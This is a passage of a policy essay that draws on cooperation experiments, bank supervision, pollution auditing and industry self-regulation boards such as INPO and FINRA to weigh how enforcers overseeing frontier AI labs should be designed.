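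### When several people must agree

A group can also make punishment more legitimate by requiring its members to agree on it, which is the all-must-agree rule on a small scale. A 2019 review, *Punishment: one tool, many uses*, cites several experiments in which punishment by consensus increased cooperation more. It also notes that many studies of peer punishment don't report how many people punished the same player, so readers can't tell whether one penalty would have worked as well as several.

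Those benefits may depend on players knowing what others did. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* found that requiring consensus to punish did not increase cooperation when players received unreliable information about one another's actions. Under similar conditions, *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* found that having a single punisher ended the punishment of cooperative players but did not increase cooperation either. An enforcer overseeing AI labs will rarely know as much about a lab's conduct as players in the standard game know about one another, so its situation is probably closer to these two experiments than to the more encouraging ones.

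### Separating numbers, choice and cost

The main experiments changed several things at once. The table lists how many people could punish, how the single or strongest punisher got that power, and how much each unit spent on punishment took from the target.

| Experiment | Comparison | How the punisher got the power | Target's loss per unit spent | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Gorman and colleagues | Everyone or one player | Random draw every round | 3 | About equal |
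| Carpenter and colleagues | Everyone or one player | Fixed for the whole game | 2 or 3 | 56% with everyone, 33% with one |
| Nosenzo and Sefton | Everyone or one player | Random draw, then fixed | 1 | 89% with everyone, 55% with one |
| Gross and colleagues | Equal or concentrated power | Players' choice | 1, rising with power | Higher with concentrated power |
| Gross and colleagues, twin groups | Equal or concentrated power | Imposed by the researchers | 1, rising with power | No significant difference |

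The number of punishers doesn't explain the pattern, because a single punisher matched shared power in one experiment and fell well short of it in two others. Cheap punishment isn't enough to explain it either, because the strongest players in the twin groups could punish as cheaply as those in the original groups, and cooperation still declined.

The price of punishment matters mainly when it limits the largest possible penalty. Earlier experiments in which spending one unit on punishment took only one unit from the target had mixed results, yet Nosenzo and Sefton found contributions of 89% at that price. A free-rider in their game gained 20 points and could lose 48 if both of the other players used all their tokens. In a comparable experiment with a weaker effect, the free-rider gained 8 and could lose at most 3. Both results fit the deterrence condition from the first section.

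The volunteer's dilemma experiment showed that groups tend to leave punishment to the member who can do it most cheaply. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) found that this happens even when that member loses money by punishing, and suggests that centralised punishment may have begun this way.

### Punishers who profit

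The monitors in Nosenzo and Sefton's experiment could make money by doing nothing, whereas an enforcer that earns money from punishing is tempted to punish. The first experiment in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, which had 950 participants, gave one player $20 to keep or split equally with another. In some versions, a third person could deduct $5 or $10 from the first player whatever that player had decided, and in some of these the third person received a bonus for doing so. Paying the punisher undermined cooperation. A player who expects to lose money to a paid punisher either way has little reason to be fair. The result adds to the case against letting a body that oversees AI developers keep the fines it collects.

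A punisher can also take bribes from the people it is supposed to punish. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2017), in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, let players offer bribes to a leader who had the power to punish them. Allowing bribes reduced contributions by about a quarter. Giving the leader more power reduced contributions further, although stronger punishers normally increase them. The simulated bribers in the previous section also did best under a very strong authority.

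The researchers then tried making the leader's conduct visible and giving the leader a stake in the common fund. These remedies worked in some versions of the game. But when the leader was weak and the fund paid poorly, they reduced contributions even further, perhaps because players who could see the leader behaving badly gave up on the fund. An AI regulator whose actions are made public may therefore also need a way for its leaders to be replaced.

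Leaders can abuse their power even when no one bribes them. In an experiment by van der Heijden and colleagues (2009), a leader divided a team's earnings and could keep all of them. Having a leader raised average contributions by 73% and earnings by 37%, but cooperation collapsed in teams whose leaders shared unfairly.

### The effect on welfare depends on the setting

Because each experiment uses its own rules, when two produce different results it is hard to tell whether punishment or something else explains the difference. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, addressed this by varying 14 features of the game at once. They recruited 7,100 people online and ran 180 versions of the game, each with and without peer punishment. Groups had 2 to 20 players and played for up to 30 rounds.

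In the first 160 versions, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes fully without any punishment. The researchers repeated each of the last 20 versions 8 to 12 times to get more precise results. In those versions, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though the drop in earnings could be due to chance.

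The effect on earnings varied widely around those averages. Among the last 20 versions, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best case and reduced them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst. These extremes probably overstate the true range, since Alsobay and colleagues attribute only a little over a third of the variation to real differences between the versions. Even so, a legislature could not assume that a rule will leave the companies better off just because it improves compliance.

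Whether players could talk to each other was the best predictor of success, more than three times as important as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if the players could communicate. The cost and strength of punishment, which earlier researchers had studied closely, hardly improved the predictions, though Alsobay and colleagues caution that this may result from a flaw in their statistical model.

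Communication may help players agree on what deserves punishment and who should impose it. *Punish and Voice* offers some support for this. In rounds 16 to 20 of its experiment, players contributed an average of 14.5 units when they could both punish and send messages about how people should behave, 10.7 when they could only punish, and 9.9 when they could only send messages. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, but the difference persisted after the researchers removed both options, when contributions were 9.1, 3.8 and 5.1 respectively. A body overseeing AI developers could apply this with little effort by publishing clear reasons with each penalty.

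It is also hard to predict which rules will work. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the last 20 results. On average, both groups did little better than predicting the same result every time, and none of the 553 people beat the statistical model. This is a reason to test a new enforcement arrangement before making it permanent.

### Applying the results to AI companies

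The experiments used groups of three to five players who met repeatedly, and that group size is a fair match for the number of frontier labs. The finding most likely to carry over is that results under a single enforcer are uneven because they depend so heavily on who holds the power. An agency has more safeguards than a student in an experiment, but one director or minister may still decide whether it confronts a lab.

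Peer punishment is less likely to work as well among AI developers. Participants in O'Gorman's experiment earned about £5.50 in an hour, and the satisfaction of punishing someone far outweighs the few pence it costs. A company that punished another by ending a valuable partnership would have to justify the loss to its shareholders. Competition law may also limit the communication that made punishment work best.

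Elections among AI labs would also differ from those of the Ugandan farmers, who were choosing someone to protect a fund that belonged to all of them. If labs elected their own enforcer, the people harmed by a dangerous model would have no vote, and the labs might prefer someone who punished nobody. An enforcer whom the public's representatives appoint and can remove is a closer parallel to the one the farmers elected.

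Like the race models, these experiments measure welfare by the players' own earnings and leave out harm to the public. If a catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the industry, the rise in contributions matters more than the loss of earnings, as long as the contributions make AI models safer.

The largest gap in these experiments is that none compares one outside enforcer with several who share jurisdiction over the same group. When power is dispersed, the players punish one another, and when it is concentrated, usually one player punishes the rest. The experiments are therefore more informative about whether labs should police each other than about whether a national agency should share its powers with states or other regulators.

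## Evidence from banks and polluting factories

American bank supervision offers a comparison missing from the laboratory experiments, because two outside enforcers have long shared authority over the same banks. A bank with a state charter (its licence to operate) answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

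Both sets of examiners visit the bank, read its loan files and rate it from 1 to 5, where 1 is best. A bank rated 1 or 2 raises few concerns. Regulators usually begin informal action at 3 and issue formal orders at 4 or 5. A poor rating can also raise the bank's insurance premiums or block a merger. The rating largely determines whether regulators sanction the bank, though it is not itself a sanction.

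### Two examiners for the same bank

Banks choose their supervisors when they choose their charters, so a simple comparison of strict and lenient supervisors would also reflect differences between the banks that chose them. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by using a 1994 law that Congress passed to reduce paperwork. Under the rules that followed, state and federal examiners took turns at the same bank, switching every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank was small. The schedule didn't depend on the bank's condition, so if both used the same standard, neither should have given consistently worse ratings.

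Federal examiners did give worse ratings. The table shows their share of all the rating changes between 1996 and 2010.

| Banks in the rotation | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the states and the Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| Shared by the states and the FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

Federal examiners issued about 1.6 times as many downgrades as state examiners, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as almost twice as many. Federal examiners also issued 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners then reversed some of the federal downgrades, so a bank's rating tended to worsen after a federal visit and recover after a state one. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest on the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

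Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned less in federal periods, although their lending grew at the same rate. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. An AI lab that knew when its stricter inspector was coming could prepare in the same way.

The same study would not work on frontier labs because there are too few of them. A first federal visit led to about 7 more downgrades than upgrades per 100 banks, which is easy to detect among thousands of banks. If five labs had the same rotation for ten years, federal examiners would make 25 visits and produce fewer than two extra downgrades, too few to distinguish from chance.

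### Whether the stricter examiners were right

The rotation shows that federal examiners were stricter, but not whether they were too strict, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened later. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their 2008 bailout money, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at larger discounts. Among individual banks, a gap one standard deviation wider went with a 40% higher chance of later becoming a "problem bank". This held after they accounted for the size of the disagreement in either direction, since a large disagreement might only mean that a bank was hard to assess.

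This part of the evidence is weaker because nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random. A struggling state might have had both softer examiners and more failing banks. A problem bank is also defined as one that examiners rate 4 or 5, so the result for problem banks partly uses earlier ratings to predict later ones. The results for bank failures and asset sales don't have this flaw. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they can't establish cause here, and that the best rate of bank failure may not be zero. In their 2013 abstract, they stated that inconsistent regulation makes rules less effective, but in the journal version (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) they claim only that it may.

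Examiners may also disagree because they know different things. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts supervisors' ratings from public data with 70–80% accuracy. Actual ratings were closer to the predictions when examiners were based farther from the bank and had less access to private information. A state examiner's better rating could therefore sometimes reflect local knowledge. But if local knowledge were the main explanation, we would not expect banks with lenient state examiners to run into more trouble later.

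### Why the state examiners were softer

A 2012 draft of the study by Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences between states to regulatory capture. The 2013 version found no support for corruption as an explanation, since state examiners were not softer in states with more official corruption. Contrary to the usual "revolving door" argument, examiners were stricter in states where more of them went on to jobs in finance, perhaps because those states employed better examiners.

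The local economy had the most effect on the gap between state and federal ratings, which was about 50% wider when unemployment was one standard deviation higher. State officials seem to have been reluctant to be strict with banks when jobs and credit were scarce. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The size of the budget and the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

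State examiners were especially lenient with large banks. This could be because large banks pay higher supervisory fees, employ more people, or are harder to understand.

A state that depends on AI labs for jobs and tax revenue could go easy on them for the same reason, even if no one lobbied or bribed its officials. Rules against taking a job at a lab would do little to prevent this. An enforcer with a wider territory would depend less on any one local economy, but a national government may regard its leading labs as important to the whole country, and its regulator could then be as reluctant to act as the states were in a recession.

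### Taking turns is weaker than acting together

Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors both oversaw the same bank in every period. This was close to the any-one rule, since a bank had to satisfy the stricter of the two. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks that moved to alternating examinations with similar banks whose supervision did not change, over the eight quarters before and after the move.

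The banks in the rotation received better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. They also had lower expenses, which was the purpose of the law. The comparison assumes that the stricter supervisor prevailed when both were involved. Agarwal and colleagues could not observe this directly, but they think it likely because banks would otherwise have kept failing federal examinations.

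This suggests that a second enforcer for AI developers adds less if the two take turns. A lab may release several models during one enforcer's year, and it could save its riskiest release for the lenient enforcer's year.

### Banks that change supervisors

The rotation applied to banks that kept their state charters. A state bank could leave both of its supervisors by switching to a national charter, which placed it under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). National banks could also switch to state charters.

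Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, examined moves between national and state charters among small and medium-sized banks from 1993 to 2012. Of the national banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that stayed received an upgrade at their next examination, compared with about two thirds of those that left. Of the state banks with the same rating, about a third of those that stayed and about half of those that left received an upgrade. After allowing for differences in the banks' finances, Rezende estimated that a move from a national to a state charter reduced the chance of a rating of 3 or worse from 12% to 5%, and that a move the other way reduced it from 13% to 4%.

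Banks benefited from switching regulators in either direction, whereas if one regulator had simply been more lenient, only banks moving to it would be expected to benefit. Rezende suggests that regulators may have competed for banks by treating newcomers better than the banks they already supervised. Most chartering authorities have a reason to do this because they are funded by fees from the banks they supervise.

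The improvement in ratings may have a more innocent explanation. Regulators are supposed to turn away unsound banks, so those that manage to switch may be healthier in ways that the data don't show. Rezende addressed this by using differences in the fees that state and national regulators would charge a bank of a given size, since a bank may switch to save on fees even if its condition hasn't changed. Ratings still improved after a switch in this analysis. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched failed more often, which suggests that their ratings were too generous.

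A new supervisor can be too lenient by accident. Silverton Bank moved to a national charter in August 2007 with a rating of 2, although OCC examiners had just found significant weaknesses. The OCC did not complete a full examination until June 2008, 17 months after the previous one, though the rules allowed at most 12. It then lowered the rating from 2 to 5, and the bank failed in 2009. A lab that moved to a new regulator might gain a similar grace period while officials learned how its systems worked.

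Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, attribute the move to closer scrutiny by its previous regulators. The OCC had been examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve disliked its "option" mortgages, which let borrowers make very low payments at first while their debt grew.

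Congress abolished the OTS in 2010 and made it harder for banks to switch regulators. But Countrywide's loans might have gone bad under any supervisor, so this single case cannot show how much the choice of regulator mattered.

### Washington Mutual and its backup regulator

The OTS was the main regulator of Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $300 billion in assets. The FDIC was the backup regulator and could examine the bank and take enforcement action if the OTS did not. The bank collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

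*Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' finding that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) criticised Washington Mutual's lending for five years without taking enforcement action to stop it. A later report by the subcommittee's staff, described in The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, counted more than 500 deficiencies that the OTS identified at the bank between 2004 and 2008. Yet the agency kept the bank's rating at 2 until 2008. Washington Mutual was the largest institution the OTS oversaw and paid 12–15% of its budget.

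The FDIC also noticed the risks. Every year from 2005 to 2008 it asked to use its backup powers, and the OTS resisted. The OTS limited the number of FDIC staff on site and refused to let them join an examination or review loan files. It also denied them a desk at the bank for four months, according to Desilver, in *Turf war distracted regulators*.

An agreement between the agencies made this resistance possible. As the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General explain in *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), the agreement required the FDIC to show that the bank was high-risk before it could see the bank's information, but the FDIC needed that information to show the risk. Deposit insurance premiums also depended on the OTS's ratings, so the FDIC could not charge the bank more for the risks it had found. The two agencies argued about the rating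 through much of 2008, and the OTS gave way seven days before the bank failed.

The FDIC still had the legal power to act alone. It held back because of the procedural steps involved and because acting would have damaged relations it needed for its other cases. A senior official told the Senate investigators that independent action would have looked like an "act of war" against the other agencies. The FDIC had good reason to think that the OTS would not act, so this was not quite the volunteer's dilemma.

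The inspectors general concluded that risky lending was the main cause of the bank's collapse. John Reich, who had led the OTS, instead blamed a $16.4 billion run on deposits after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. The run explains why the bank failed that week, but not the years without enforcement.

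A backup enforcer adds the protection calculated earlier only if it can act independently, and Washington Mutual's backup depended on the main regulator for evidence. A law that names a backup enforcer for AI labs would need to give that enforcer its own right to inspect the labs' models and records. The law could also set a deadline by which the backup must act or publicly explain why it has not, so that stepping in would be routine instead of hostile. This one failure cannot show how often backups work, because the Senate rarely investigates cases in which a backup quietly prevented a collapse.

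### The case for letting banks choose

Some research finds that competition among regulators helps. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, studied why banks switch between the three main federal regulators and how they perform afterwards. Regulators seemed to specialise, so a bank that was changing its strategy could improve its performance by moving to one that suited its new business. Switching also let banks leave examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and tried to minimise their own effort. An AI developer might similarly want to leave a regulator that blocked unfamiliar safety methods to avoid the work of approving them.

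Rosen's earlier research was less favourable. American Banker's *Research Scan* reported his finding that banks that switched regulators between 1980 and 1993 did worse than similar banks that stayed. He suspected that some managers wanted new examiners who didn't know the bank and would be easier to mislead.

Convenience also explains some switches between regulators. Since the financial crisis, most switches have been by small banks moving from national to state charters. In the Richmond Fed's *Shopping for Bank Regulators*, the law professor Arthur Wilmarth notes that a state regulator is more likely to answer a small bank's phone call.

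The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that competition among regulators cannot have caused the 2008 crisis. Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not choose their regulators, and Britain's Northern Rock failed under a single national supervisor. These cases are good evidence that regulator shopping did not cause the whole crisis, and they show that a single enforcer can fail too. They do not show whether shopping made the crisis worse at banks that could choose their regulator and did.

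The benefits Rosen found and the drawbacks Rezende found can both be real, because Rosen's 2003 study looked at how well banks performed and Rezende looked at whether their ratings were accurate. For frontier AI, accurate safety judgments matter more than financial performance. A lab might well earn more after moving to a regulator that understood its business, but the public could still be less safe.

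### One fine and many paper mills

Economists have also studied factories, whose pollution mostly harms outsiders, as a dangerous AI model would. American paper mills have permits that limit what they discharge into rivers, and they regularly report their discharges to regulators. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) tested whether fining one mill changed how other mills in the same state behaved.

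An additional fine cut the statewide rate of violations by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all of this drop came from mills that were not fined, because they responded nearly as strongly as the fined mill. A study of the fined mill alone would therefore have missed most of the deterrence. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

Shimshack and Ward attribute the effect to the regulator's reputation. A mill does not know its chance of punishment, *p*, and raises its estimate when it sees a neighbour fined. In the five-lab example, where skipping the tests gains a lab $380 million and the penalty is $1 billion, a lab complies if it thinks its chance of punishment is above 38%. If one well-publicised prosecution raised every lab's estimate from 20% to 50%, all five would start running the tests.

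This favours giving at least one enforcer authority over every lab. If each lab answered only to its own national regulator, labs would learn little about their own regulators from a fine in another country. They would still learn from each other's fines if several enforcers each covered all the labs, although each enforcer would have to earn its own reputation for enforcement.

The mills were not part of an experiment, so if a state imposed a fine during a wider crackdown, its other mills may have reacted to the crackdown as much as to the fine. The mills also reported their own discharges, so some of the improvement could in principle come from more careful reporting. And a fine that persuades a mill to run its treatment equipment properly may not persuade a lab to give up a lead worth billions. However, a new AI regulator would have no record for labs to judge it by, so its first few cases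 could have an unusually large influence, and the harm from a weak settlement could be as large as the benefit from a strong one.

### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants in heavily polluting industries had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned some plants to a new system and left the others under the old one.

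Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

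Because the experiment assigned factories to the new system at random, it is stronger evidence than the study of paper mills, at least for the system as a whole. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating measurements mattered most.

Some current AI bills rely on private assessors, who would face a similar conflict if labs chose and paid them. A central fund could pay those assessors even if there were only five labs. Checking their accuracy would be harder than checking a chimney measurement, which a second technician can roughly reproduce, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Random assignment would also achieve little if only two or three firms could do the work and all of them wanted other business from the labs.

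### Twice as many inspections

The same researchers also tested whether the Gujarat regulator simply needed to inspect more often. The regulator normally decided which plants to visit, but in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the researchers randomly selected plants for extra visits, which more than doubled how often inspectors came.

Inspectors cited the selected plants for violations more than twice as often as the others. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters among them or to impose costly penalties on them. Compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

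The regulator already concentrated its limited visits on plants that it suspected of serious pollution, so the additional random visits mostly uncovered lesser violations. It reserved severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for the worst offenders. For an ordinary violator, more inspections therefore raised the chance of discovery but hardly changed *p* × *F*. Using a model of how the regulator and the plants respond to each other, the researchers estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

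In Gujarat, enforcement was limited less by the number of inspections than by the regulator's knowledge of where to look and its willingness to punish the violations inspectors found. If a legislature doubled an AI regulator's inspection budget, it could get twice as many reports without any increase in penalties.

A regulator overseeing five labs could visit them all, so it would use its discretion mostly to decide which models, tests and internal messages to examine at each one. A fixed checklist would make it easier for labs to predict those choices. But Gujarat's officials could use past readings to identify the plants likely to be the worst, while an AI regulator may have no earlier disaster to learn from. Officials could also abuse their discretion, and an experiment with only one regulator cannot show whether a second would prevent that abuse.

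## Industry boards and rival companies as punishers

The plants in Gujarat got lenient reports from auditors they had chosen and paid. An industry board has a similar weakness, since the companies it oversees pay for it and usually help govern it. One such board still helped force out the leaders of an American electricity company in 1988, but another seems to have done little to reduce its members' pollution. Much of the difference comes from what a company loses if it ignores or leaves the board.

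### Inspectors borrowed from other power plants

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission recommended strict public regulation but also told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, kept its powers to license plants, fine their owners and shut them down.

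Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title describes the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when an accident at the worst-run plant could have turned the public against all of them. StoneTurn, a consultancy whose review of the industry's safety draws on Rees's book, says the utilities also hoped to escape stricter regulation.

In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks at the site, and took another week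 or two to write and review its findings. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people whom a government agency could not afford.

INPO used what StoneTurn calls "management by embarrassment". It graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of the other guests, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

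The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged lower premiums for sites with better grades. The insurer expected utilities to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and the Deepwater Horizon commission thought the insurer would quickly consider cancelling the cover of any that did.

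This link to insurance can make a weak sanction strong. Suppose expulsion from an industry board costs an AI lab $20 million in lost reputation. That would not deter the lab from skipping tests to gain $380 million, even if expulsion were certain. But if the lab also lost insurance it needed to operate, expulsion might cost it billions.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Much of INPO's reputation for toughness comes from one case, Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant, and several executives then lost their jobs because of INPO's harsh criticism.

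INPO's own chronology suggests that its warnings had less to do with the closure. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set it out in a letter to the utility's board, and the utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds that performance is declining and warns the two top executives |
| December 1985 | INPO returns early and gives the plant a 5, its lowest grade |
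| June 1986 | The NRC criticises the plant's management |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board and asks the utility to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |

The plant ran for more than a year after INPO first gave it the lowest grade. The insurer had been entitled to a copy of every INPO evaluation since November 1984, but it did not stop the plant either.

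The NRC acted on reports of operators sleeping on shift from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers first complained to the utility's managers and went to the NRC when that achieved nothing. INPO learned how bad the situation had been only after the shutdown. Witnesses in the utility's internal investigation said operators had played video games, had rubber band fights and, on one occasion, all been asleep in the control room at once.

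INPO had more influence once the plant was closed, because Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. Zech, the NRC's chairman, promised in 1988 not to allow a restart until the agency was satisfied that the public was safe. INPO told the utility's board that moving the same managers into new jobs would not solve the problem, and Pate's letter gave the NRC the same criticism. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, the shutdown had reportedly cost the utility $58 million by late January. Austin resigned on 3 February.

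It is unclear whether INPO could have achieved this alone. It had privately warned the same executives for more than two years, and they had responded defensively. INPO knew much more about the plant's management than most outsiders could, but only the NRC could impose such severe consequences for ignoring that knowledge.

INPO may have become stronger later. The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, and Wallace, in a presentation on the institute, listed shutdown as a possible result of its pressure. No plant received a 5 between the late 1980s and the commission's report, so this has rarely been tested.

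### A private board beside a public regulator

A board like INPO could make a public regulator less active because of the volunteer's dilemma, in which each party is tempted to leave the work to another. In 1982 the NRC reduced its special inspections of how utilities managed their plants because INPO was doing similar ones.

In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was still using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports to check that they had not missed anything, but could not keep copies or base enforcement on them. However, in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. Unlike the NRC, INPO does not publish its warnings, so the public heard less about those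 problems.

INPO argues that people at the plants speak more freely when its reports are secret, and it won a nine-year court case to keep them that way. But a 1985 review commissioned by the utilities recommended naming the best and worst plants. StoneTurn reports that the industry rejected only this recommendation. An AI board would also have to choose whether to publish its grades. If it kept them secret, labs might show it evidence they would otherwise hide, but customers and legislators could not act on the grades.

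American nuclear plants did become safer. By 2011 they had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and their collective radiation accident rate was about a sixth of its 1980s level. The Deepwater Horizon commission gives INPO part of the credit. But the NRC regulated the same plants throughout, and every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group to separate the board's effect from the regulator's. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes accused both bodies of lax plant inspections, and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

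Voluntary schemes have done worse where they filled a gap in public regulation. The commission describes how in 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) left large investment banks to assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities that had resisted rules on toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary plan for storing it, and federal officials left the matter to them. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

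### A chemical industry code with little behind it

In 1984, gas leaked from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in a major industrial disaster. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and it spread to more than 50 countries. Members agree to follow codes on safety and pollution that go beyond the law. The American industry association can expel a company that does not comply, but an expelled company can still make chemicals.

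King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) is the best-known study of the American programme. The programme's supporters expected shared norms and peer pressure to change member companies, while critics expected some companies to join for the good name and leave the effort to others. King and Lenox found that this opportunism could overcome peer pressure even in a powerful association, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

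Companies choose whether to join, and those that join may already have polluted more than others, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in data on 3,278 American plants from 1988 to 2001. They used factors that made a company more likely to join but should not otherwise have affected how much its plants polluted.

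Even after the correction, the programme did not appear to work. An early draft of the research reported no reduction in pollution at members' plants. In several of its estimates, their air pollution per unit of output, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7–9% relative to that of other plants. The average plant was cutting this measure by about 6% a year. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list both this research and King and Lenox's among the studies that found such programmes counter-productive.

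The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same period, and other researchers cite their work as evidence that self-regulation can improve safety. The two results are compatible because members have more reason to follow advice on preventing explosions, which destroy their own equipment and injure their own workers, than advice on preventing pollution, which mostly harms people outside the plant. A board without strong sanctions may therefore help AI labs prevent thefts of their models, which all of them want to avoid, but do much less about dangers that fall mainly on the public.

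The results from 1988 to 2001 apply to an earlier version of the programme, which the industry has since changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included outside verification. From 2005, every participant needed certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Certification makes a violation easier to discover, but the association still has to be willing to punish it.

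### Brokers who cannot leave

American stockbrokers answer to a board with much stronger powers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It is a private body, but every brokerage firm must join it to trade securities. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how FINRA works.

FINRA monitors and examines more than 3,000 firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. Fees from the industry fund FINRA, so its capacity to punish doesn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress. Its $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as that of the SEC, the federal agency that supervises it.

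The SEC approves FINRA's rules and requires most FINRA directors to be independent of the industry. A broker can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own cases, so either body can start one, as under the any-one rule. But a contested penalty may have to be upheld in several reviews.

The SEC once supervised brokers' self-regulation less closely. According to an essay for the Cato Institute, an early SEC chairman wanted the government to keep its power in reserve, like a loaded shotgun behind the door. Self-regulation turned out to have gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more control over rules and penalties.

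The courts have also limited how quickly FINRA can expel members. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to do so before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion can put a broker out of business, and courts are reluctant to let a private body do that on its own authority. The Cato essay calls this a dilemma for any similar body. Without close government supervision, the body may exercise public power without being accountable, but supervision brings the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

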